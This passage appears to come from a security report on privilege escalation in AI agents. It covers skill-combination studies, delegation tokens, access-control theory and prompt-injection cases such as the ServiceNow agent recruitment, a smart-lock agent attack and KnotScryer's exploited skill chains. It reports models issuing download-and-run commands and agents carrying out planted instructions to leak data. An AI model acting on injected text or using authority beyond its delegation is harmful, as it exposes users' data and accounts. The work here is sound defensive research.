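Spera looked for joint dependencies in 900 task records from two public benchmarks of tool use and found them in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). Such a dependency may be harmless, as in Spera's travel example, where booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check.

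The 42.6% suggests that a security map built only from single arrows would misrepresent many ordinary tasks, but it does not measure how often agents have dangerous combinations of permissions. In the benchmark with the higher figure, an automated rule identified the dependencies and people checked only a tenth of the records. Spera had not yet completed a planned replication on two other benchmarks.

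### Why people cannot review every combination

Ten tools form 45 pairs, which a careful reviewer could check in a day. Fifty tools form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. At five minutes each, checking them all would take more than 1,700 hours, or about a working year. A 51st tool would add 50 pairs and 1,225 groups of three.

The GitHub token described earlier gave an agent about 40 tools, which form roughly 780 pairs. A review of every pair would miss any harm that requires three tools, such as one to read a malicious message, one to fetch private data and one to send that data out. It would also go out of date whenever an MCP server added a tool.

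A reviewer can save time by starting from harmful outcomes, such as account takeover, and working back to the permissions they require. Software can automate this search, but it also needs the rules for how one action enables another. If nobody has recorded that changing an email address redirects password resets, neither the reviewer nor the software will find the account takeover.

### How many flagged combinations are real risks?

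In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this for agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent new abilities. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used a program to search each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting other programs. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. For example, reading files and sending data together counted as possible data theft.

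The program flagged 869 skills that matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. Of these pairs, 47,075 (22.25%) matched at least one forbidden combination. File reading combined with network access appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs.

Most of these flags were false alarms. The program searched for words and patterns, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a skill handled credentials. A language model separately labelled 50 of the skills, and its labels for file reading matched the program's barely more often than chance would predict.

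Wang and colleagues therefore examined 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each flag, and a person made the final decision. A flag counted as a real risk if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible, even if the pair had never harmed anyone. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of flags were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

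One pair can receive several flags, so the share of flagged pairs that are risky can differ from 18.2%. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all 211,575 pairs carry a real risk, assuming that a pair's flags are either all valid or all false. Without that assumption, their data put the share at no more than about 6.8%, though this limit also depends on the 18.2% estimate.

Even if only 4% of pairs are risky, that matters when people install many skills. Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would contain nearly two risky pairs on average. But real users don't choose at random, and many would install at least one of the 869 skills that the program flagged individually.

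A weakness of the human check is that only one person made the final decisions, after seeing both models' verdicts. The reviewer never overruled the models when they agreed, which could mean that the models were right or that their verdicts influenced the reviewer.

Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever a user installs a skill, takes less than a millisecond, and blocks the most serious combinations. But for each of the five combinations they rate as critical, the reviewer judged at most a quarter of the flags valid. If those rates held in use, at least three in four blocks would be mistaken, and users would probably learn to override them. The researchers also suggest asking for confirmation when data passes from a file-reading skill to an unrelated skill with network access. This should interrupt users less often, because it depends on what the agent does with the skills.

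### Does the model carry out the harmful sequence?

Having the necessary skills does not mean that an agent will misuse them. Wang and colleagues tested this with a "dropper", a sequence that downloads a program and runs it. They showed each model the text of real skill pairs and directly asked for the sequence. The Claude models could issue commands in a permissive setup, and the researchers recorded those commands without checking whether a download succeeded. Each model had nine trials:

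| Model | Issued commands to download and run | Issued only the download | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The researchers also put the request to six models from other developers. These models had no tools, so the test measured only whether they agreed in writing. Three of them, two from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, complied fully in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-max did so in only one.

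A model's behaviour in one test does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. In separate trials that described capabilities abstractly and covered more kinds of attack, Sonnet 4.6 attempted forbidden actions in 10 of 27, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 4 of 27.

The dropper tests also don't show that the skill pairs caused the behaviour. In a further experiment with the six other models, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the dropper pair. The researchers did not run this comparison on the Claude models.

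An attacker would usually have to plant the request in something the agent reads. Wang and colleagues tried this in 27 of the abstract trials and in 17 trials with instructions hidden in files, and no model attempted the forbidden action. Their results therefore don't measure how many of the risky pairs an attacker could exploit in practice.

A company still shouldn't rely on its current model to refuse. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Haiku 4.5 would have turned nine refusals into nine attempts to download and run a program, with no change to the agent's permissions.

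## How does an agent come to use someone else's authority?

The confused deputy mentioned earlier was an agent with wide permissions acting for a person with few. An agent with few permissions can also do serious harm if it can get a program with more permissions to act for it. In both cases one party supplies the instruction and another supplies the authority, a problem much older than language models.

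### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time on shared machines. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, SYSX, so Tymshare let it write to any file there.

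The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer who had no right to access the billing file learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in SYSX and let it overwrite the records.

Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write.

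The obvious fixes had flaws. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output in SYSX, but some users had a right to put files there. Refusing only the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, including any added later. Tymshare instead added a command that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before opening a file. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the command didn't cover authority over things other than files.

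Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. Spera uses "capability" for anything an agent can do, but Hardy uses it more narrowly for something that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file to give.

Agents mostly identify resources by name or number. If a ticket mentions invoice 1182, the agent passes that number to the billing tool, which uses whatever credential the connector holds. An agent also takes instructions from more parties than the compiler did. The text it works from can contain instructions from the company, the user, a customer and another agent, and an ordinary tool call doesn't record which of them prompted it.

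### Three kinds of confused agent

A shared agent with its own service account can have more access than the people who use it. If the account can read every personnel file, a junior employee can ask what a manager earns, and only an instruction to the model prevents the agent from answering.

An agent can also run with its creator's rights. If an employee connects an agent with their own login and shares it with the team, everyone who uses it can use the employee's access. If the employee is later promoted, the agent gains the new rights too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that systems often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it. The company then cannot tell from the log whether the employee, the agent or a colleague using the agent was responsible.

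Finally, an agent that lacks access to a sensitive tool can message an agent that has access and ask it to use the tool. If the second agent trusts messages from other agents, the first has in effect gained access to the tool.

### Five routes for an attacker

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, formally model privilege escalation in both single agents and groups of agents. In their model, an agent escalates its privileges when it takes any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request. Actions include messages to other agents as well as tool calls. Each action includes its details, so paying the wrong account counts as escalation even if the task requires a payment.

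Under this strict definition, an agent that looks up a harmless record it didn't need has also escalated. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance, so a security system cannot simply compare each action with the list. They also assume that agents escalate only when an attacker prompts them to, which leaves out mistakes such as the PocketOS deletion.

By going through every kind of input and action in their model, they arrive at five routes for an attack:

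1. A malicious user gives the agent instructions directly.
2. A tool returns a result that contains an attacker's instructions, such as a web page or message.
3. An attacker plants instructions in a database from which the agent retrieves background information.
4. One agent sends instructions to another, which carries them out with its own authority.
5. An unverified agent from a third party misuses tools it already has.

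The researchers demonstrated the fourth route in a simulated home. The user installs a web browser with a search agent from an outside source. Another agent in the household system already controls the smart lock. The search agent has no tool for opening doors, but its developer has hidden an instruction in its configuration. When the user asks for an ordinary web search, the search agent broadcasts a request to the other agents to unlock the front door, and the lock agent unlocks it.

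Ji and colleagues showed that instructions planted in a web page could make even a benign search agent send the same request. They reproduced the attacks on other systems, including one in which agents message each other individually. These were proofs of concept, so they don't establish how often the attack would succeed.

Another of their demonstrations is more like the case of Hardy's compiler. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. A homeowner asks the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker has added text to the message that substitutes a different ID, so the attacker gets access. The attacker supplied the ID that the agent used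 with the homeowner's authority, just as the Tymshare customer had supplied the name of the billing file.

Ji and colleagues also built SEAgent, which tracks such flows between agents and tools and can block them as they happen.

### ServiceNow's agents recruited one another

ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to handle IT tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to it. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, reported that a weak agent on the platform could recruit stronger ones.

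Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported a feature for discovering other agents. ServiceNow put all agents published to the same chat channel into one team and marked each as discoverable. When an agent couldn't complete a task alone, a background component looked for a teammate that could.

Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the problem, put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised IT tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then wrote instructions in the description of a new ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the agent followed the instructions and brought in the second agent. The two agents copied the contents of a confidential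 ticket into Costello's ticket, which Costello could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role, and used agents to email data out of the system.

Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the conversation, unless the company configures them otherwise. This prevents a junior employee from using the rights of a powerful service account. But in Costello's test the administrator started the conversation, so an agent following the planted text could use the administrator's rights, even though the text's author had almost none.

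ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. There was no software bug, and customers could change the settings. But the risky arrangement was the default, and according to AppOmni, many users did not realise that their agents were in a team.

AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call one that changes records. It also recommends "supervised" mode for powerful tools, which requires a user to confirm each action. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it benefits when people worry about them, but neither measure requires that product.

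### A built-in agent that made a login flaw critical

AppOmni's other finding began with a conventional software flaw (CVE-2025-12420). ServiceNow had let outside agents communicate with its own. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow shipped the same secret for this connection to every customer. A caller who presented the secret could impersonate any user by giving that person's email address, without a password or a second login check.

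AppOmni judged the risk from this alone to be "relatively minimal". An attacker could send support staff a misleading request in an employee's name, but could not see the reply.

ServiceNow also shipped a record-management agent that could create records in any table, including the tables that hold user accounts and their roles. An attacker posing as an administrator could use the agent to create a new account and give it administrator rights. The agent only had to be active, not available in a chat channel, so a customer that had never deployed it could still be exposed.

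The tool that created records was in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation before each change. But the agent accepted the answer from the conversation in which the attacker was posing as the administrator, so the attacker could approve the changes. Supervised mode would have helped only if the confirmation request had reached the real administrator.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the shared credentials and removing the agent. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* record, ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts and gave updates to customers who host their own. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that nobody had seen the flaw exploited when it became public in January 2026.

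The vulnerability database GCVE classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent's role in it better than the login's. Fixing the login closed this route, but an agent that can write to any table would make the next login flaw just as serious. AppOmni warns that customers can still build equally powerful agents, and advises them to review new agents before deployment and switch off unused ones.

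### From borrowed logins to named delegation

The remedies are all meant to keep track of whose authority a program is using for each action, which is the information the compiler lacked. Most build on OAuth, the standard behind the access tokens described earlier.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent have exactly one identifier, backed by a short-lived cryptographic credential. It advises against fixed API keys, which tend to stay valid for a long time and work for anyone who copies them. It also requires that the language model have no access to credentials. The surrounding software should attach them to requests, so that planted text cannot make the model reveal them.

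**A token can name both the user and the agent.** In Kasselman and colleagues' proposal, the token's `sub` field identifies the user and its `client_id` field identifies the agent. The system that receives the token must take both into account. It can then refuse to let the agent take an action that the user may take in person, and log whether the user or the agent acted. South calls this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the agent is indistinguishable from the user.

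Each time an agent needs help from another agent, it should exchange its token at the authorisation server for a new one with fewer rights, meant only for the next step, instead of forwarding its own. OAuth has had a standard for such exchanges since 2020. Kasselman and colleagues likewise say that a tool should not pass an agent's token on to the service behind it, because anyone who steals the token there could use it for other purposes.

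**Delegation should only reduce authority.** The server must refuse any request for rights that the incoming token does not already carry. Otherwise, an agent could use the exchange to gain authority instead of delegating part of its own.

Separate identities would have made Costello's ServiceNow ticket attack easier to trace, but would not have stopped it, because the administrator really had started the conversation. Narrowing would have stopped it if the first agent's token had covered only the ticket it was categorising, because that agent could not then have passed on a right to read the confidential ticket.

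The login flaw came earlier, when the system decided who the user was. Narrowing a token correctly doesn't stop the server from issuing it to an impostor, but it would have limited the damage, provided the server never gave the record-management agent rights over user accounts.

Kasselman and colleagues also address the misplaced confirmation. Their proposal requires the authorisation server to obtain the user's approval separately, for instance through a notification on the user's phone. A click or reply in the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this doesn't fit well when approval becomes necessary halfway through a task.

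### A refund, from user to billing system

Suppose a support worker, Priya, is allowed to refund any customer up to $500. A customer writes that the company charged them $40 twice on invoice 1182. Priya asks the main support agent to handle the ticket, and that agent uses a sub-agent for billing.

1. Priya signs in to the authorisation server and approves the main agent's request. The server issues a token that names Priya and the main agent. It covers this customer only and allows refunds up to $100.
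2. The main agent reads the ticket and the invoice and concludes that the customer is owed $40. It presents its token to the server and asks for a narrower one for the sub-agent.
3. The server checks that the new rights fall within the old ones. It issues a token that names Priya and the sub-agent, and allows one refund of up to $40 on invoice 1182.
4. The sub-agent sends the refund request to the billing system with this token and proof of its own identity.
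5. The billing system checks the token, confirms that Priya may still issue refunds and that the request is within the token's limits, then pays the refund and logs both names.

| Holder | Customers covered | Largest refund | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | All | $500 | While she holds the job |
| Main agent | One | $100 | One hour |
| Sub-agent | One invoice | $40 | Five minutes, one refund |

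The sub-agent has only the rights allowed at every level above it in the chain. In this example, it can refund at most $40, the smallest of the $500, $100 and $40 limits. If Priya's limit fell to $20 while the agents were working, the billing system's check in step 5 would reduce the sub-agent's limit to $20 as well.

Suppose the ticket contains a hidden instruction to refund $5,000 to someone else. The main agent may request a token for this refund, but the server will refuse because the request exceeds the agent's own rights. If the hidden text instead leads the agent to conclude that this customer is owed $100, the server will issue the token and the billing system will pay. The chain limits what a confused agent can do with Priya's authority, but it cannot check whether a refund within those limits is deserved.

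Without the limit on the number of refunds, the sub-agent could keep issuing $40 refunds until its token expired. South recommends limiting the number of operations because an agent can do so much in a short time that an expiry date alone gives little protection. A limit also caps the damage if the company is slow to withdraw a token.

An ordinary OAuth scope is too coarse for this example. A scope such as "issue refunds" doesn't specify an invoice or an amount, so the token needs extra fields and the billing system needs code to check them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass between the components of a service. Such a token can include the refund amount, so a component cannot reuse it for a different amount.

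Each exchange also requires a call to the authorisation server, which adds delay. South describes token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits that avoid this by letting the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. These tokens resemble Hardy's capabilities because whoever holds one has the authority it describes. But a company may have trouble withdrawing a token after several agents have made narrower copies of it.

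### What a formal model of delegation guarantees

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that tokens are a poor fit for chains of agents because a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it. Ibrahim and Li instead store delegations in a graph and check the current graph at every request. If Priya withdraws her delegation to the main agent, the sub-agent's path back to her disappears and the next check fails.

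They distinguish six types of delegation:

- full, with all of the user's rights
- scoped, with only some of them
- conditional, such as only from within the company's network
- depth-bounded, with a limit on how many times agents can pass the authority on
- temporal, with a start or expiry time
- group, which requires approval from several people.

In the refund example, Priya's delegation would combine the scoped, temporal and depth-bounded types. A depth limit of one would let the main agent appoint the sub-agent but prevent the sub-agent from appointing another.

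Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system lets an agent use a permission on a resource, three conditions hold:

- some human has that permission on the resource
- an unbroken chain of currently valid delegations leads from that human to the agent
- the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

The proof works because the system grants an agent access only if a permitted human has authorised it, directly or through other agents, and it has a suitable session. An agent with no chain of authorisation back to a permitted human therefore cannot get access, even if it has a suitable session.

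In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one sub-agent the right to read a design document and another the right to change code. If the document contains an instruction to publish the code, the reading agent cannot carry it out. But it could pass the instruction back to the planner, which could ask the coding agent to act on it. The coding agent has a valid chain of delegation back to Alice, so the permission check would succeed.

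The theorem also doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks at each hop. All three conditions could hold even if every sub-agent received all of Alice's rights within the project. Ibrahim and Li leave it to each company to define when one scope is narrower than another, since there is no general answer to questions like whether reading ten salaries is more or less authority than editing one budget. Their guarantee covers only requests that go through the checking system, which an agent can bypass if it finds a stored password.

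The checks are fast. On the largest test, with about 786,000 relationships modelled on Google Drive, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the agent rules. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks were much slower. Ibrahim and Li used a single machine and synthetic data, which may be more regular than a real company's permissions.

### The finance chief's agent in a shared channel

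A delegation chain starts from one person, but agents increasingly work for groups. South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, which include access to salaries. When someone else in the channel asks a question, the agent's answer reveals what their colleagues earn.

Using the rights of the person who asks is better, but can still expose information to people who shouldn't see it. If the head of personnel asks about salaries in a shared channel, the agent can properly look them up, but everyone in the channel can read the reply. The agent therefore has to consider who will see the answer as well as who asked for it.

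The cautious rule is to use only the information that every member may see, which is the intersection of their rights. Suppose the channel has three members:

- the finance chief can see salaries, forecasts, budgets and invoices
- the financial controller can see forecasts, budgets and invoices
- an analyst can see budgets and invoices.

The agent can then use budgets and invoices. If a contractor who can see only invoices joins, the agent loses access to the budgets too, although nobody's own rights have changed. The agent now cannot discuss most of the finance department's work, so the finance chief may be tempted to go back to the broader permissions.

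The rule is most restrictive in groups whose members have access to different information. A sales manager who can see customer contracts and an engineer who can see technical plans may have no confidential documents in common. An agent limited to documents that both people can see could use neither the contracts nor the plans, even if the company created the channel so that the two could plan a project together.

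Checking permissions for everyone in a channel also takes computing time. If a search finds 200 documents and the channel has 40 members, a simple implementation needs 8,000 permission checks. At Ibrahim and Li's median of about 7 milliseconds per check, running them one after another would take almost a minute. Running them in parallel would be quicker, as would checking whole groups of employees at once, but the documents may be in several systems that define groups differently.

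Even a correct intersection can become out of date, because someone who joins next month may be able to read this month's answers. The agent's memory may also contain salaries from a private conversation with the finance chief, so the company would have to apply the same rule to that memory as well as to new document requests.

Companies can avoid some of this by having the agent reply privately, using the rights of the person who asked, but then others in the channel can't see the exchange. They can also give the channel's agent its own account with access to a chosen set of documents, and treat joining the channel as permission to see them. Someone then has to regularly review both the documents and the channel's membership.

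Actions need a different rule from answers. If Priya asks an agent in a shared channel to issue a refund, her rights should usually be enough, because a colleague who sees the confirmation does not gain the ability to issue refunds. But the agent also has to be sure the instruction came from Priya and not from a colleague's message earlier in the conversation.

OAuth was designed for an application acting on behalf of one person, and South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared by several people. Systems that decide access from detailed attributes of users and documents can help, but they are complex to build.

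### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has not yet agreed on a standard for delegation between agents. The proposal furthest along is from Kasselman and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. An IETF working group on the identity of software has adopted it, and the group's version replaced the original draft in September 2026. The new version is still a draft and mainly explains how to combine existing specifications.

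Some of those specifications are also unfinished. June minutes from the same working group describe the material as a "maze of OAuth specs", some of them standards and some not (IETF, 2026). In July the group was still revising its formats for software credentials and hoped to finish before the next IETF meeting, according to IETF notes.

Competing proposals on agents and delegation are arriving faster than experts can read them. At a meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June, the identity specialist George Fletcher presented 32 drafts from the previous six months, seven of them about how delegation should work. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record no agreement on the problem these drafts should solve. Fletcher argued that fields naming one user and one agent are too limited for delegation. Dick Hardt, the editor of the OAuth 2.0 standard, said OAuth lacks the right foundation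 and suggested considering a new protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments at the time.

Several individual drafts try to fill particular gaps. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable record of every delegation in a chain, so that the billing system could check that Priya's authority had passed through the main agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts the working group's approach to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

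A company can already give its agents separate identities and exchange tokens within its own systems. Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are harder, because both companies must understand the same record of who delegated what. Kasselman told the June meeting that the group could extend existing OAuth deployments in the short term, but changes requiring new infrastructure could take nearly a decade.

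## Can hidden escalation paths be found before anyone uses them?

The account takeover described earlier takes only two permitted steps, so a careful reviewer might spot it. Other paths run through several agents, or depend on permissions an agent doesn't have yet but could get. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied whether anyone can predict these paths from current permissions and the rules for changing them.

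### Can a given actor ever obtain a given right?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent permissions as an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In one of their examples, a program called Sam creates two files and shares them with another program, Joe:

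| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A command checks that the matrix contains certain rights, then changes it by adding or removing rights, or by creating or deleting subjects and objects. Here, the owner of a file can give anyone any right to it except ownership.

Suppose Sam owns Code and we want to know whether Joe could ever read it. Sam could grant him the right, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects like Sam from the matrix before checking. Without Sam, nobody owns Code, and no command can let Joe read it.

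This case is easy, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every permission system whether a right can leak. They built a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited memory. Each subject stands for one memory cell, its rights record what the cell contains, and each command carries out one step of the computation. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

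The theorem still allows proofs about particular systems. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can always decide whether escalation is possible. Such systems are unrealistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard the one-operation case is. An algorithm also exists for systems whose commands can't create subjects or objects, but it probably needs exponential time in the worst case.

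Hidden escalation paths are harder to find when an organisation's agents can create accounts or other agents and give them rights, as ServiceNow's record-management agent could. No tool can always tell whether such a system contains an escalation path. If agents can use permissions but not change them, software can often work out quickly what those permissions allow. This is a good reason to prevent agents from changing permissions, or to let them do so only through a few fixed operations.

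### Why the take-grant model is easier

The take-grant model shows what a few fixed operations can achieve. As Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, it represents a system as a graph, with arrows labelled by the rights that one party has over another. Only four rules can change who holds which rights:

- **Take:** if A has the "take" right over B, A can copy B's rights for itself.
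- **Grant:** if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any of its own rights.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and hold rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

An algorithm can check whether one party in a take-grant system could obtain a right over another. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create as many objects as they like. This works because every take-grant system has the same rules, so researchers could prove in advance which patterns of arrows let a right spread. Harrison and colleagues' model instead lets the designer write any commands, including ones that simulate a computer.

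If either of two subjects holds a take or grant right over the other, and they cooperate, rights can pass between them in both directions. An agent that can read another agent's stored credentials has something close to a take right over it. A company should assume that its agents will cooperate, because planted text can make them do so.

Information can also spread without any transfer of rights. Under Bishop's "post" rule, if one subject can write to an object and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second as through a mailbox. Many paths between agents work this way, with one agent writing a note or record that another reads and acts on.

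### Attack graphs

Security teams already use attack graphs to map how an intruder could move through a network. Each arrow in the graph represents a step with explicit preconditions and a result, which may satisfy the preconditions of the next step. In Costello's ServiceNow attack, recruiting the stronger agent required, among other preconditions, that both agents be in the same team, so putting them in separate teams would block this path.

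Software can link steps into an escalation path only after someone has described each step. That is manageable for known software flaws, but an agent can combine ordinary tools in ways nobody has written down.

### Parisel's model of influence between agents

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, looks for risky links between agents without listing individual attack steps. The method places a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root, divisions below it and individual resources at the ends of the branches. It then scores how far apart two actions are:

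distance = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that contains both resources. The root has depth 0, so two resources that share only the company get a factor of 1/2. Two in the same division (depth 1) get 1/8, and each further level divides the factor by four.

F is a multiplier for sensitivity, from 1 to 2. A resource with no special label gets 1, and the others depend on whether the label concerns approving access or having it:

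| | No added sensitivity | Confidentiality or integrity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Access | 1.20 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

Integrity here means protection against wrongful changes. A resource also inherits the labels of everything above it in the tree. The formula uses the larger of the two resources' multipliers.

Two resources that meet only at the root, with a multiplier of 1.75, score 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. Two resources in the same department at depth 1, with the maximum multiplier of 2, score 2 × 1/8 = 0.25.

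Parisel keeps the range of multipliers narrow so that sensitivity never outweighs position in the tree. Any two resources in different divisions score at least 0.5, while two in the same division score at most 0.25. The canteen menu and a public press page, if they belong to different divisions, would score higher than payroll and the company's bank details in the same division. Two actions on the same resource always score zero, even if one reads a database and the other deletes it. Parisel calls the score a "compositional blast radius", but acknowledges that it measures how far apart resources are in the tree, not how severe an operation is.

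#### From resources to agents

The next step is an influence graph, which has an arrow from agent U to agent V if both of these conditions hold:

- U can write to a resource that V can read, or the two can message each other directly.
- The greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read is at least a threshold, θ, which the company chooses.

If the agents can message each other, the calculation uses all their actions. The agent that receives a message can also influence the sender, because its reply can contain instructions.

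Parisel then cautiously assumes that an agent can cause any action available to the agents it influences, even through a chain of agents. The company sets a second limit on how far apart the actions within one agent's total reach may be. It must also explicitly approve every arrow in the graph.

Finally, a collusion test looks for dangerous pairs of agents. They need not intend to cooperate. A pair fails if any of these is true:

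1. U can approve V's access to something, and U can influence V.
2. U can approve V's access to something, and V can influence U.
3. U can influence V, and their combined reach covers two areas that the company wants to keep separate.

#### A record that one agent writes and another acts on

In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests a release and another decides whether to allow it. The threshold is 0.21875 and the budget is 0.5.

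1. The requesting agent can write a market-risk report in Finance. It also writes evidence to a review queue.
2. The deciding agent reads the evidence. It can also read a deployment policy in Engineering.
3. Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1. The report and the policy therefore score 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which meets the threshold and creates an arrow from the requester to the decider.
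4. The deciding agent writes its approval to another queue, which gives the requester access to the release.

The pair fails the second condition of the collusion test because the requester can influence the agent that controls its access. If someone planted false information in the requester's sources, it could end up in the evidence and lead to approval. Both agents are within their individual budgets, so checking them separately would not reveal the problem.

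The example also shows a weakness, because the deployment policy determines the score even though it plays no part in the path. If the decider lost access to the policy, the greatest distance would fall to 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. The arrow would disappear and the pair would pass, although the requester could still mislead the decider in the same way. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary least-privilege controls.

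The model can also raise false alarms, because anyone who approves a request has to read something about it. A failed test is therefore a reason to check how the approver verifies the evidence.

The support agent's account takeover could also go undetected. One agent performs both steps, so the collusion test does not apply. If customer records and logins belong to the same division, they score at most 0.25, within the example's budget of 0.5. A rule that explicitly covers the combination of the two permissions, as in Spera's minimal unsafe sets, would detect it.

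A company with 100 agents, each with 40 possible actions, would need at most about 16 million comparisons to build the graph, which is manageable. But Parisel gives only a constructed example, so nobody knows how many real paths the method would find in a working company, or how many false alarms it would raise.

### KnotScryer: can the agent carry the data across?

Two permissions can form a path only if the agent can get data from one to the other. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, built a tool called KnotScryer that checks this for agent skills. It links the output of one skill to the input of another only if four conditions hold:

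- The second skill accepts the kind of data that the first produces.
- The agent can see the first skill's output.
- The agent can supply the second skill's input.
- The skills' text or code contains evidence that the agent can do both.

KnotScryer then looks for paths that take private or untrusted data to a forbidden action, such as sending it outside or running it as code. It drops a path if a step along it removes the danger or requires explicit authorisation. It checks each remaining path by tracing a marker along it and using a language model to judge whether an ordinary task could connect the steps.

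Li and colleagues ran it on 13,598 skills that the ClawHub registry had labelled clean, and it reported 612 dangerous chains. They then attacked every chain, using three agent frameworks and three models. They planted content where the first skill would read it and gave the agent an ordinary task that called for only that skill. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the harmful final step in either of two attempts.

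| Chains exploited | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The average was 79.2%. For each model, fewer than 3% of the chains failed in all three frameworks, so nearly every chain worked somewhere.

In one demonstration, an agent had a skill for reading Outlook email and another for sending email. The user asked it to check the inbox and "handle what's needed". A phishing message told the agent to use the sending skill to forward audit information, and the agent sent contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused. The attacker in this test knew which skills were installed and named the right one, but a real attacker might have to guess.

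These results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, whose planted instructions never led to a forbidden action, even with the same model, Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues chose chains in which the agent could pass data along, and gave the agent a task that led it to the planted text. Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on such details.

#### How many chains does it miss?

The 79.2% measures how often a reported chain works. Li and colleagues say they can't measure what share of all dangerous chains KnotScryer finds, but their comparison with simpler methods suggests the share is small.

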